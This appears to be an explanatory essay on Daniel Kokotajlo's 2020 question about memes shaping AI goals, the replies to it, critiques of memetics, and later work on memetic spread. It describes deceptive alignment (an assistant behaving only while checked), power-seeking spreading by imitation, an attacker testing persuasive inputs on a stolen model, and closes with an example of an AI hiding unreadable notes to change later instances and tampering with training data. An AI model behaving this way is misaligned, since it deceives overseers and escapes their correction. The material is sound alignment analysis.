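# Daniel Kokotajlo's "What if memes are common in highly capable minds?": AI goals shaped by self-propagating ideas

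## The 2020 post and the ideas it builds on

*What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (2020) is a question of about 500 words on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Daniel Kokotajlo posted it on 30 July 2020 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for people who work on or worry about advanced AI. He ends by thanking the alignment researcher Abram Demski for reading a draft and suggesting better terminology. Kokotajlo had left a PhD in philosophy and worked during 2020 at two small research groups, AI Impacts and then the Center on Long-Term Risk. He later became known for quitting OpenAI over doubts that it would behave responsibly, and as first author of *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive.

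Kokotajlo's post is about where an advanced AI system's goals come from. Much alignment writing describes such a system as an agent with a goal that training gave it, well or badly. Kokotajlo asked what would follow if the system's goals instead depended on the ideas that had taken hold in it so far, as people's goals do on one view. He raised this as a possibility, without arguing that AI systems would turn out this way, and listed four implications that he called vague. He later recalled that the idea came partly from how poorly people fit the model of an agent with stable goals.

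### Memes

The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene*, long before it came to mean an internet joke. He used it for the things that people pick up from one another, such as tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots or building arches. Memes pass from brain to brain through what he called, in a broad sense, imitation, much as genes pass from body to body through sperm and eggs. The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, keeps to that original idea and counts whatever people copy from each other as a meme, whether it is the opening four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or the whole work.

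Dawkins used the word to argue that evolution does not need DNA. It needs copying, variation among the copies, and selection, meaning that some variants get copied more than others. For example, people change a joke's wording as they retell it, and they retell the funnier versions more often. After enough retellings, the joke may be much better than the original, though nobody tried to improve it.

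A meme can spread without benefiting its host, the person who holds it. Blackmore's grimmest example is the European witch persecutions, in which an estimated forty to fifty thousand people died. Hofhuis and Boudry studied the mass trials in the German city of Trier and concluded that nobody gained from them. The persecutors made no money, the trials were slow and expensive, and whole communities suffered. Hofhuis and Boudry argue that beliefs about witches had accumulated features that kept them spreading whether or not anyone benefited. Even if this is not the full history of the witch hunts, it illustrates how an idea can direct what many people do for a long time without serving any of them.

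Memetics, the study of culture in these terms, has many critics. Some object that culture does not come in discrete units as genes do. Rival theories of cultural evolution treat genes, rather than cultural items, as the ultimate beneficiaries. Blackmore concedes that many scholars doubt the concept is useful. But Kokotajlo's question requires only that ideas pass between minds, change on the way and affect what their hosts do next, so it matters little whether anyone can count them.

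### Goals that training did not choose

The post's other source, which Kokotajlo calls "the paper", is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), on how trained AI systems might acquire goals of their own. Developers choose a measure of success, the base objective, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until it scores well, so developers don't write the model's behavior line by line. Often the resulting model has only learned habits that work well. But training might also produce a model that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that rate highly by some criterion stored inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", since it sits one level below the training algorithm) and its criterion the mesa-objective.

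Something can produce good results without being an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does no searching.

The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective because of how training selects. Write θ for the model's parameters and π for its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. If the model is a perfect optimizer, then

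$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

On the left, the training algorithm picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. On the right, the model picks its policy by its own objective, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear on the left, so training does not rule out any mesa-objective that leads to high-scoring behavior in training.

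Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, the agent earns the same score whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second objective will competently pursue the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not across the situations it may meet later. A robustly aligned agent would still look for doors.

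They also offer humans as an analogy, but warn against pressing it hard. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and it produced minds that care about food, company and mating, which used to go along with reproduction. Some people now decide not to have children. In this account, human aims are stand-ins for reproduction that evolution installed. Kokotajlo's post offers another description, in which people get many of the aims that matter from other people after birth.

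### Ships and sailors

Kokotajlo compares a person to a ship in the age of sail, and the memes in the person's head to the sailors aboard. The hull stands for everything else about the person, such as genes, nutrition and age. Kokotajlo claims that knowing whether the ship is fast, or has a large hold or many cannon-ports, would help predict where it will go next, but that it would help more to know whether the crew are French or English, and whether they are merchants, pirates or soldiers.

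The hull partly explains how the ship came by its crew. A ship with a big hold will probably spend more time in the hands of merchants, but soldiers often sail such ships too, and Englishmen sail ships that Frenchmen built. To explain the current crew, one also has to know what happened when its predecessors met other crews, including the fights and the money that changed hands in port. These encounters stand for a person's contact with outside ideas. The ideas already in the head also play a part, since on this view memes evolve there in response to memes from outside.

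The meme-theoretic view, as Kokotajlo calls it, includes two claims. The first is that a person's current memes predict behavior better than the person's other traits do. The second is that past encounters, more than those traits, explain which memes the person has. The first could be true even if the second were false. If temperament largely determined which doctrines people took up, memes might still be the best guide to what someone will do tomorrow, but a psychologist could have predicted the memes without knowing much about the person's history. Kokotajlo offers no evidence for either claim about people. He sets out the view to ask what it would mean for AI.

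The ship comparison leaves out the copying of memes, which matters a good deal for AI. Unlike a sailor who changes ships, a meme can spread to a new mind and remain in the old one, so one group of memes could end up steering a whole population of AI systems. The hull, meaning the part of the mind that isn't made of memes, is also harder to identify in an AI system than in a person. Computer architecture clearly belongs to it, but a language model's parameters already carry ideas from the human text used in training.

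Kokotajlo contrasts this with what he calls the highly-capable-agent view, which he doesn't define. On the natural reading, it says that an advanced mind competently pursues a goal of its own, so one can predict what it will do from what it wants and what options it has. A mind that hosts memes may be just as competent, as pirates can be excellent sailors. The two views differ on how new information affects the mind. In a capable agent, it changes beliefs and plans but not the goal, while in a host, some of it can replace the goal.

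### The four implications

Imagine an AI research assistant that summarizes medical studies. Its developer trains it with scores from human graders, who reward accurate and complete summaries. In use, it reads widely and keeps notes that its later sessions and other copies of the assistant can consult. It reads an essay arguing that experiments on animals are so wrong that nobody should rely on their results. It adopts this doctrine and writes it into the notes, where other copies read it and adopt it too. The doctrine is now a meme among the assistants because it has spread beyond the session that first adopted it.

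Kokotajlo's first implication is that pseudo-alignment becomes the normal case. He mentions three ways for it to happen, each with a counterpart in the 2019 paper. In one, a system may have a stable objective that stands in for the real one, which Hubinger and colleagues call proxy alignment. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It does fine in training, but later scatters the dust again so it can keep sweeping. The assistant would be proxy-aligned if it aimed to promote studies done without animals in a field where those happened to be the best. Graders would like its summaries until it moved to a field where the best evidence came from mice.

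A system may also have a different objective and pretend otherwise because pretending helps it achieve that objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give a small example. A robot wants to reach corner B of a grid, but its training rewards reaching corner A. There will be five runs, and the developers can modify the robot after either of the first two but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A on the first two runs, it can reach B on the other three. An assistant that reasoned like this would report animal studies faithfully while graders were checking and leave them out afterwards.

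Kokotajlo's remaining case is a system that behaves well only because of some irrational tic or false belief. The paper calls this suboptimality alignment. Its example is a robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist and cleans rooms because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. Similarly, the assistant might write full and fair summaries of animal experiments because it wrongly believes that reading about the experiments turns scientists against them. Better information would then make its behavior worse. Kokotajlo leaves out the paper's category of approximate alignment, in which a model's objective differs from the base objective only because the model cannot represent the base objective exactly. The paper classes deceptive alignment as a form of proxy alignment, but one of its authors later listed it as a separate type in *More variations on pseudo-alignment*.

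Kokotajlo does not explain why these cases should be the default on a meme-theoretic view. His reasoning probably combines the two bodies of work. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many objectives look identical on any given training data, so most objectives that do well in training will be the wrong ones. Memes would add candidate goals that succeed because they are easy to pick up and pass on, so a meme would match the base objective only by luck. The essay on animal experiments, for example, reached the assistant for some reason other than improving summaries.

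This stretches the 2019 framework, in which a mesa-objective is whatever objective the training algorithm found, and what a model reads later mostly changes its beliefs about the world. The assistant's doctrine came from its reading, but it changed what the assistant was trying to do. Kokotajlo's use of "mesa-alignment problem" for this case is a reasonable extension, but the 2019 paper's arguments about which objectives training tends to produce don't necessarily apply to it.

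The system may also have no stable goal. If its objective depends on the memes it holds, and those depend on which other memes it encounters, then the objective can change whenever the system encounters a persuasive one. A month after the essay, the assistant might read a good rebuttal and drop the doctrine, or settle on a compromise that neither author proposed. An inspection that found an acceptable goal in January would show only what the goal was in January. Robust alignment, in the sense of the 2019 paper, is a relation between two objectives, and here one of them can keep changing.

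Instability partly conflicts with the previous point. Deceptive alignment requires, among other conditions, that a system care about what happens after its parameters change, and a system has less reason to be patient if its goals will soon change. The conflict is limited, because a system might foresee the drift and try to protect its current goal from new ideas. Some memes could also last because they include reasons to distrust rival memes, as many human creeds do.

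Kokotajlo also expects training to be a different job at each level of capability. Some systems may be too simple to host memes, smarter ones can host simple memes, and still smarter ones can host complex memes. Success at one level might not carry over to the next. An early version of the research assistant might pick up only turns of phrase from an essay, and its developer could get rid of those by marking them down. The later version holds a doctrine with arguments attached. Marking down the sentences that express the doctrine might only teach the assistant to keep quiet about it, or the doctrine might include a ready explanation of why people object to it. A developer's long record of successful corrections would come entirely from systems that could not hold such a doctrine. Kokotajlo doesn't say how sharp the steps between levels would be or what makes a meme simple or complex, so this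 is perhaps the vaguest of the four implications.

Kokotajlo calls the last one a "massive" problem of training versus deployment. The memes a system encounters in deployment will probably be very different from those in its training, and nobody knows in advance what they will be. The essay on animal experiments might have appeared a year after the assistant's training ended, in which case no test could have included it.

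Hubinger and colleagues had worried about the same gap for another reason. A deceptively aligned system would look for signs that training was over, and they doubted that developers could remove them all. The system might detect that it was running for longer, or that it had access to long-term memories. In their account, the change of setting gives a system with a hidden goal the chance to pursue it. The meme-theoretic view doesn't require a hidden goal, because the assistant could leave training with exactly the aims its developer wanted and then lose them in the library.

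In both accounts, the practical obstacle is that people want to use these systems for new work. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system that never met anything unlike its training could not be given truly new problems. Kokotajlo observes that the whole purpose of the AI is to go out into the world, learn, and act on our behalf. The developer could keep the research assistant away from unfamiliar arguments, but it would then be of little use for research. The alternative is to train it, using today's ideas, to respond well to ideas that do not exist yet. Kokotajlo did not suggest how to do that.

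## The first discussion: would AI systems be driven by memes at all?

The four implications matter only if advanced AI systems host memes, and the few people who commented on Kokotajlo's post mostly discussed whether they would. Donald Hobson granted that memes have a substantial effect on human behavior, but objected that the post gives no argument for going from the claim that people are highly memetic to the claim that AI systems will be. Kokotajlo replied that he had not meant to argue that AI systems will be highly memetic, only to raise the possibility and ask what would follow. He then asked whether Hobson had reasons to expect AI to be less memetic than people, and the exchange ends there.

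Someone who thinks the meme-theoretic view has a one percent chance of fitting AI can therefore agree with Kokotajlo that alignment problems are severe if that view is right. But neither man argued for any particular probability, and a lack of arguments against the idea would not be a reason to believe it.

We can look for reasons in what makes people memetic, and intelligence alone doesn't seem to be enough. Blackmore describes experiments in which a demonstrator opens a box with a reward inside, using some actions that help and others that do nothing. When the box was opaque, children and chimpanzees both copied the actions fairly accurately. When it was transparent and they could see that some actions were useless, the chimpanzees left those out but the children still copied everything. In a similar comparison, children aged three to five readily copied useless actions and none of 46 bonobos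 did. Blackmore argues that this indiscriminate copying allows memes to evolve because it gives selection more variants to work on.

An AI system that copied other agents' methods only when it could see that they served its goal would resemble the chimpanzees, however capable it was. A language model seems more like the children, because it learns by predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was sensible. Developers then train the model further to do tasks well, which may make it more like the chimpanzees. Hobson's doubt therefore seems fair, and whether memes would drive an AI system probably depends more on how it learns than on how capable it is.

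### Which minds, and how many

The alignment researcher Daniel Filan instead asked what sort of environment AI systems would provide for memes, including whether human memes would fit AI minds. His example of a poor fit is a physics simulator. Its structure differs from that of most human minds, and it lacks the memes people already hold, to which other human memes have adapted. The idea that representation theory, a branch of algebra, is a good way to think about quantum operators might still be useful to it. "GPT-8", Filan's name for an imagined future language model, might be very receptive to human memes, because it would learn to predict what people type on the internet, which memes affect.

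"Receptive" could mean that a model can represent memes or that memes direct what it does. To predict what a flat-earther will write next, a model has to represent the flat-earther's ideas, but it does not have to act on them when someone asks it to plan a flight. Kokotajlo's implications hold only if memes direct what the system does. Filan's point shows that a language model would have plenty of memes available, which makes adopting them easier but not certain.

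Filan also asked how large the population of AI systems is. If there is one very smart AI and many computers at the level of a spreadsheet program, the smart one has no other system to exchange memes with. If many smart systems work in much the same way, they might form their own pool, where the memes that did well could differ from human ones and be harder to predict. There might also be several pools, with systems communicating easily within each pool but little between pools because they are built differently. AI agents now exchange messages in large numbers. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) hopes for technology that would stop people's agents from being swayed in conversations with other agents.

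A lone AI system could still pick up a doctrine from human writing, as the research assistant did, so two of Kokotajlo's worries (unstable goals and unfamiliar ideas after deployment) apply even without a population of AI systems. A population adds selection for ideas that spread well from one AI system to another. Another commenter wondered whether one system could contain a population if it kept creating small specialized models, testing them and keeping the best. One of these models might eventually take over the mechanism that chose between them. The commenter was not sure that this made sense.

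In reply to Filan, Kokotajlo described a scenario that worried him. At first there are few AI systems and they aren't very smart. They mostly host normal human memes, and as far as anyone can tell, including the systems themselves, they are perfectly aligned. Then people deploy them much more widely, and perhaps they get smarter too. AI systems turn out to be a different environment for memes than people are, in a way that wasn't apparent before, so different memes flourish and "bad things happen".

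This scenario differs from deceptive alignment in that nobody is hiding anything. Testing could still miss the problem. Suppose an AI system passes on an odd idea in one of every fifty exchanges with other systems. If it has ten exchanges before it drops the idea, it passes it to 0.2 others on average, and the idea dies out. If it has two hundred, it passes it to four, and the idea spreads. The systems could be identical in both cases. A developer who tested one of them, or a dozen, would see an idea that hardly ever catches on. Kokotajlo gave no such numbers and did not say what the bad things would be, but the scenario requires only a meme that spreads better among many AI systems than among a few.

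### Whether memes decide anything

One commenter denied that memes should count as causes of behavior. The commenter argued that highly capable minds get what they need by using predictive models of the world, themselves and other people, and that memes have no such models. So even if memes were the best way to explain what people do, they might not account for most of the decision-making.

This is partly right, because knowing what varies between people helps to predict how they will differ. You can predict which side of the road a driver will use from the country she is in, but not from how her eyesight works, since that is much the same everywhere. Yet almost all of the mental work of driving is seeing, paying attention and planning. Memes could likewise be the best predictors of behavior while making up a small part of the thinking behind it.

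A meme can even predict behavior without influencing it. Suppose anxious people tend to stay at home and also to believe the world is getting more dangerous. The belief would help predict who stays in, but talking people out of it would not get them outdoors. If all memes were like this, the ship comparison would fail, since replacing the crew would not change the ship's course.

But the commenter's reason for ruling memes out, that they cannot model or plan anything, doesn't show that they can't drive behavior. The address typed into a car's navigation system cannot plan a route either, but changing it changes where the car goes. For AI safety, the useful test is to change the meme, keep everything else the same and see whether the behavior changes. If removing the doctrine about animal experiments from the research assistant's notes makes its summaries fair again, the doctrine was influencing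 them, whatever share of the computing it took up.

The commenter walking_mushroom offered a middle position, in which memes change how people pursue their objectives but not the objectives themselves. For example, everyone craves social connection, but people understand that craving differently, partly because of the culture they grew up in. A more rational agent might find the best way to reach its objective and no longer be influenced by memes. The commenter thought this was less likely in open-ended tasks, where people build new solutions on old ones and early memes can have lasting effects.

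If this is right, Kokotajlo's point about unstable goals is weaker than it looks, especially for specific goals. If a system aims to win at chess, memes can do little to change what counts as winning, but a system that aims to "help people" could keep that aim for years while its idea of help changed completely.

Another commenter predicted that AI systems exchanging memes with each other and with people would face many stag hunts. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone, so hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does too. The commenter expected these situations to emerge unpredictably because memes would evolve quickly, perhaps faster among AI systems than among people. They thought a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips, was less likely, and that people falling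 for memes made by AI was more likely.

The commenter did not explain the claim about paperclips, but stag hunts show how memes could matter to agents whose goals never change. If both hunters have picked up the custom of hunting stags on Mondays, each has a good reason to follow it, and a different custom would have led them to do something else. So shared ideas might help predict what AI systems do together, even on the highly-capable-agent view.

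### The scientific case against memes

When walking_mushroom asked what had led him to the idea, Kokotajlo could not remember anything specific. He mentioned his thinking about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, and about agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed agents are. He had also read and liked *The Meme Machine*, Blackmore's 1999 book on memetics, but, as far as he recalled, only after writing the post. The post therefore depends less on the scientific standing of memetics than its title suggests, though some of what he and the commenters say does rely on it.

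The main objection is that ideas lack the discrete units and faithful copying of genes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out, a guest who tastes a cake and tries to make another will probably arrive at a different recipe. People often come to believe in God after meeting several believers, so one can't always trace an idea to a single parent. That belief is also tied to others, such as beliefs about forgiveness or retribution, so it is hard to say where one meme ends and the next begins. *The Trouble with Memes* similarly argues that people rarely transmit cultural information faithfully and that it mutates constantly as they communicate.

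The anthropologist Dan Sperber added a subtler problem. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that even very similar items linked by a chain of causes need not be a case of memetic inheritance. If the guest likes the cake, a Victoria sponge, and goes home to bake one from a recipe she already knew, the two cakes are alike and the first led to the second, but she copied nothing. Sperber thinks most culture spreads this way.

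Blackmore (2010), in *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution*, replies that critics have taken the comparison with genes too literally. Dawkins's broad definition allows some memes to be discrete and others not, and people copy printed text much more accurately than dance steps. Genes have had about four billion years to evolve accurate copying, while memes have had a few million at most. In her later chapter, Blackmore adds that perfect copying would leave no variation for selection to act on. She answers Sperber with a distinction from the philosopher Maarten Boudry. Replication occurs when the receiver uses what she knows to extract something new from a message, but not when the message only evokes something she already had.

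This is a good answer to the charge that memes don't exist, but a definition this broad does little to predict which memes will spread. Blackmore accepts that calling a tune a powerful meme because it is common explains nothing, so she and two colleagues tried to test whether children who had never heard the opening of Beethoven's Fifth would choose to play it more often than the openings of three other symphonies. The experiment failed because every child old enough for the task already knew the music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that explaining why one idea spreads better than another usually requires ordinary psychology. For AI, we would still have to study what particular systems find persuasive, even if we called the ideas memes.

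Most of Kokotajlo's post holds even if the objection is correct. An essay can change the research assistant's goals even if the assistant misremembers half of it. John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology and former meme enthusiast, concluded in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009) that culture evolves but contains almost nothing that replicates as genes do, and that the ordinary vocabulary of ideas, practices and institutions is enough. One could rewrite the post in those terms and keep all four implications.

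The delayed-failure scenario is more vulnerable to this objection, because it needs an idea to stay recognizable as it passes through many hosts. Even there, faithful copying may not be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which individuals are bad at working out what others believe but tend to adopt whatever seems most common. That tendency corrects many of their errors, so the population's mix of beliefs stays fairly stable from one generation to the next. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) disputes that this general kind of copying is enough for natural selection, but ideas can spread and do harm without natural selection in the strict sense.

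AI systems can pass on a text without changing a character, and two copies of one model will probably understand it in much the same way, so the complaint about inaccurate copying applies less to them than to people. Sperber's problem may apply more, because a language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and a message that seems to convert it may only bring out something it had before. Developers would want to know whether this has happened, because they could look for a doctrine that was already in the model before releasing it, but not for one that nobody had thought of yet.

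The encyclopedia also points out that one can describe the history of science as a struggle between selfish memes or as scientists choosing theories that explain more, and that the first description does not show that anything is manipulating the scientists. Likewise, an AI system that changed its aims after hearing a good argument might be learning. Kokotajlo's question of how to ensure that AI reacts "appropriately" to new memes therefore includes the hard problem of telling good persuasion from bad.

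### *Persuasion Tools*

Four months after the post, Kokotajlo (2020) linked back to it in *Persuasion Tools*, which considers how AI could help memes spread among people. He labeled the new post speculation. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually through better-targeted propaganda, better recommendation feeds, and chatbots, among other things. He thought defenses would improve too, but that the balance would shift somewhat toward persuasion, making societies worse at noticing and solving problems, including AI safety problems. He also expected ideologies to become harder to leave and better at winning converts, partly because believers would use the tools on themselves. He gave a five percent chance that this was a more important cause than AI alignment.

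In *Persuasion Tools*, the hosts are mostly people, and the AI can be a simple tool with no goals. Kokotajlo also makes a forecast, which he had not done in July. A commenter said that the situation was really about the advantage some values have in winning people over, not about AI, and Kokotajlo agreed.

The same commenter doubted that the results would be very strange. The values that spread best under new technology should resemble those that spread best just before it, and most of them would already be common. Nobody would end up devoted to paperclips, because it is hard to persuade people to value them. Kokotajlo agreed about paperclips but wasn't sure that memes evolve fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The commenter's argument is also weaker against the delayed-failure scenario, since values that have long appealed to people need not appeal to AI systems.

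One of the tools on Kokotajlo's list would work on AI systems but probably not on people. He called it the "Imperius Curse", after a spell in the Harry Potter books that gives one person control of another. It is an input that gets its target to adopt a belief or ideology, or even switch sides in a conflict. He thought it was more likely to work if meme theory applies to AI as it does to humans. An attacker could steal a copy of an AI system and test messages on it until one worked.

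## Attempts to make the idea precise, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 Kokotajlo coached a team on memetics at AI Safety Camp, a program where people try out research on AI safety. Harriet Farlow, Nate Rush and Claudio Ceruti each wrote one post in the team's series, "Machines vs Memes". They said they were not AI safety experts, and Rush called his post a beginner's attempt. They asked where memes would fit in the usual description of a trained AI system and which memes would spread, two questions that Kokotajlo had left open.

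### A third objective

Farlow starts from the comparison between evolution and training. In her version, the base objective is to replicate genes, and the mesa-objective is what people want for themselves, such as survival and sex. She proposes that memes add a third, "memetic" objective, which is to replicate memes.

Her main example is religion. A faith passes from parents to children and between friends, through services, conversation and books. It may spread partly because it helps believers, for instance by making them more generous to each other or giving them a community. Many religions also encourage marriage and discourage contraception, which helps replicate genes. But some require their clergy to be celibate, so a priest may bring hundreds of people into the faith without passing on any genes.

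However, the three objectives are different kinds of thing. A mesa-objective belongs to a mind that searches for ways to achieve it, whereas a religion does no searching, and nobody has to want it to replicate, since the priest may only want to serve God. Religions become common or disappear depending on how well they get copied, so replication is more like a second base objective. On this reading, two processes with different standards shape the same mind, which fits Kokotajlo's expectation that pseudo-alignment would be the normal case.

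Farlow's AI example works less well because it uses "mesa-optimizer" differently from the framework she borrows. In her example, an AI is programmed to make as many paperclips as possible. As it gathers materials and builds factories, it creates a mesa-optimizer that aims to destroy all humans because they keep getting in the way. In the framework, the base optimizer is the training algorithm, and the mesa-optimizer is the trained model itself. Hubinger and colleagues specifically warn against using the term for a subagent that emerges inside the model.

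An AI that kills people only to make more paperclips has paperclips as its sole objective and killing people as an instrumental subgoal. If people no longer affected paperclip production, it would have no reason to kill them, while an AI whose mesa-objective was to destroy humans would continue. The second kind of AI is conceivable, but hostility to humans would need to have accompanied high scores during its training.

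In the paperclip story, the programmer asks for the wrong thing and gets it. This is a failure of what Hubinger and colleagues call outer alignment, the match between the base objective and what the programmers intended. Memes would more naturally threaten inner alignment, the match between the base objective and the model's own objective.

Farlow also points out that AI models reproduce racism and sexism from their training data, and infers that they probably absorb many other cultural traits. She expects memes to matter more as AI systems become better connected, and suspects that the memes' effects might show up only after testing. These are reasonable guesses, but absorbing a prejudice from training data does not show that a model will pass it to another model.

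### Agents that do not choose their own policies

Rush tried to build the idea into the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent usually has a single policy. In Rush's version, it has several and can switch between them, but it doesn't decide when to switch.

Let *I* be a set of names, one for each possible policy, so that the name *i* refers to the policy π*ᵢ*. At time *t* the agent knows the policies named in *I*ₜ, a subset of *I*. A function *P*, the policy selector, picks one of them, and the agent runs it. The agent also comes across new policies, here written *N*ₜ, which join the ones it knows:

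$$P(I_t) = i_t, \qquad I_{t+1} = I_t \cup N_t.$$

Rush makes the selector part of the environment, not the agent, to represent the idea that a belief or habit can take hold of someone whether or not they want it. A selector could always pick the policy that best serves the agent's goals, but nothing in the model requires that.

Suppose a developer starts two identical copies of the research assistant. Both know only policy *s*, which is to summarize each paper as written. They might also pick up others: *q*, copying the paper's abstract; *c*, checking its figures against the raw data; or *r*, redoing the analysis from scratch. Both copies have the same selector, which picks the first policy the assistant knows in the order *r*, *q*, *c*, *s*.

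In its first session, copy A reads a note recommending *c*, and copy B reads one recommending *q*. A checks figures in data archives, where it comes across *r*, while B copies abstracts, which doesn't lead it to any new sources.

| Time | A knows | A runs | B knows | B runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *s* | *s* | *s* | *s* |
| 1 | *s, c* | *c* | *s, q* | *q* |
| 2 | *s, c, r* | *r* | *s, q* | *q* |

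From then on, because of one note in the first session, A redoes analyses and B copies abstracts. Even if B later learns *c*, it will keep running *q*, because the selector ranks *q* higher, so it will not go to the archives and find *r*.

Rush claims that this kind of path dependence exists whatever the selector is, which is too strong as a claim about behavior. A selector that always picked *s* would keep both copies behaving alike, whatever else they learned. Since *P* depends only on which policies an agent knows, not the order in which it learned them, two copies that eventually learned all the same policies would also behave alike again. The difference lasts only if early policies affect which later ones the agent encounters, as *q* does by keeping B out of the archives.

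Even if both copies would prefer accurate summaries, B still copies abstracts, because its preferences do not control the selector. Rush concludes that showing that an agent's preferences are aligned is not enough to show that its behavior will be. One must also know which policies it has learned and which of them it will use.

The reverse can happen too. An agent that would kill everyone to make paperclips does no harm if it never learns a way to do it. Rush finds this case less scary, but a highly capable agent could work out a strategy for itself instead of waiting to come across one.

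Rush concedes that a single policy in the standard model could represent all of this. If *h*ₜ is everything the agent has experienced up to time *t*, then *h*ₜ determines which policies it knows, and we can define one large policy that looks up the right small one:

$$\pi^*(h_t) = \pi_{P(I_t)}(h_t).$$

So the new model describes no behavior that the old one could not, but it separates what an agent will encounter from what will make it switch, and a developer might study these in different ways. *P* can be any function, so the model can't be used to predict anything until someone works out what makes a real system take up one policy over another. Rush says he is not trying to formalize memes, and the model includes no copying between agents.

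It also leaves the agent's preferences fixed, whereas Kokotajlo worried that memes would change the goals themselves. It fits better with the commenter walking_mushroom's suggestion that memes change how people pursue their objectives.

### Would power-seeking spread by imitation?

Ceruti added the copying by combining Blackmore's account of imitation with the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on learning by observation. In Bandura's account, an observer has to notice a behavior, remember it, be able to reproduce it and expect to gain from it. The copy does not have to be exact, so someone learning a dance can copy the steps and ignore the dancer's clothes.

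In Ceruti's version, an AI agent imitates another when two conditions hold. First, it can match the other agent's sequence of states to states it can reach itself. An agent with a wall on its left, for example, cannot follow "always go left". Second, it expects the matching sequence to bring it high rewards.

He then argues that power-seeking agents would be the most influential. A power-seeking agent acts to keep many options open, so it has more possible courses of action than other agents, and an observer is more likely to find one it can match. Power-seeking agents also avoid dead ends such as being shut down, so an observer will tend to pick up this avoidance. Ceruti concludes that one such agent could probably spread its tendencies through a whole group, even if someone removed it soon afterwards.

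The idea of power as having options has a precise form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Imagine that each state an agent might end up in has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck with one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two can expect more:

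$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, X_2)] = \tfrac{2}{3} > \tfrac{1}{2} = \mathbb{E}[X_1].$$

Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

But having options is different from displaying behaviors. When Turner and colleagues consider an agent that earns reward in only one state, its best policy is to go there and stay. An observer sees only the course the agent takes, not the others it could have taken. Similarly, someone with a passport and plenty of savings could visit fifty countries, but neighbors who see her at home every day learn nothing about travel from her. An agent with few options might show observers more behaviors if it kept moving between those options.

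A simpler argument is that an agent that avoids shutdown runs longer, so other agents have more chances to copy it. Ceruti comes close to this when he remarks that a shut-down agent cannot spread memes. But running longer would help spread everything the agent does, including how it names its files, so it would not favor power-seeking in particular.

Ceruti also sets aside the observer's rewards when he argues that power-seekers are influential, although his own account makes reward one of the two conditions for imitation. An assistant that earns its score by finishing a task and then stopping gains nothing by copying an agent that refuses to stop. Even if most reward functions favor keeping options open, so that most observers would find such behavior worth copying, those observers would already have a reason to seek power, and they would only learn how from imitation.

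Developers also don't pick reward functions at random. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power-seeking theorems don't show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

Finally, Ceruti says that imitation can arise naturally under "very mild conditions", but the experiments behind this claim needed considerable setup. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), agents had to reach goals in the right order in a simulated world, and they learned to follow an expert that already knew the order. The expert, the agents' memory and their attention to the expert were all crucial. The researchers added a training term to encourage that attention, and they removed the expert some of the time. Agents that always had the expert scored better early in training, but they came to depend on it and could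 not do the task alone. Agents trained without such a setup might not get any of this help. Language models are perhaps a better case for Ceruti, because they learn to imitate human writing from the start.

### Values that pass through long-term memory

By 2025 the discussion had moved from agents that watch each other to agents that leave notes for their successors. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd (2025) argues that developers will give language-model agents long-term memory because a worker who cannot learn on the job is not very useful. What an agent learns could then change what its values mean in practice. For example, if an AI values being helpful, harmless and honest to people, and stores the conclusion that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, its values will be worded as before but will lead it to act very differently. Herd thinks preventing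 such learning would be desirable but difficult, because it is hard to separate from the learning that makes agents useful.

Herd's example needs only one agent. In May 2025, Alex Mallen published *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It is about how a value held by a few instances of an AI (running copies of the model, each working on one task) could become common across instances. In a footnote, Mallen cites "Machines vs Memes" as one of a few earlier discussions of similar risks and describes it as proposing a form of selection separate from the base optimizer and the mesa-optimizer.

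In Mallen's example, an AI occasionally realizes that it dislikes something about how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it responds in a trivial way, such as by replacing meaningless filler text in its input with something more pleasant. But sometimes it writes a note, in a form that people cannot read, to make later instances care more about AI welfare. It keeps this secret because it expects the company to object to the cost. Over time the concern might grow strong enough for the AI to try to take control of the company, for example by secretly tampering with the data used to train future models.

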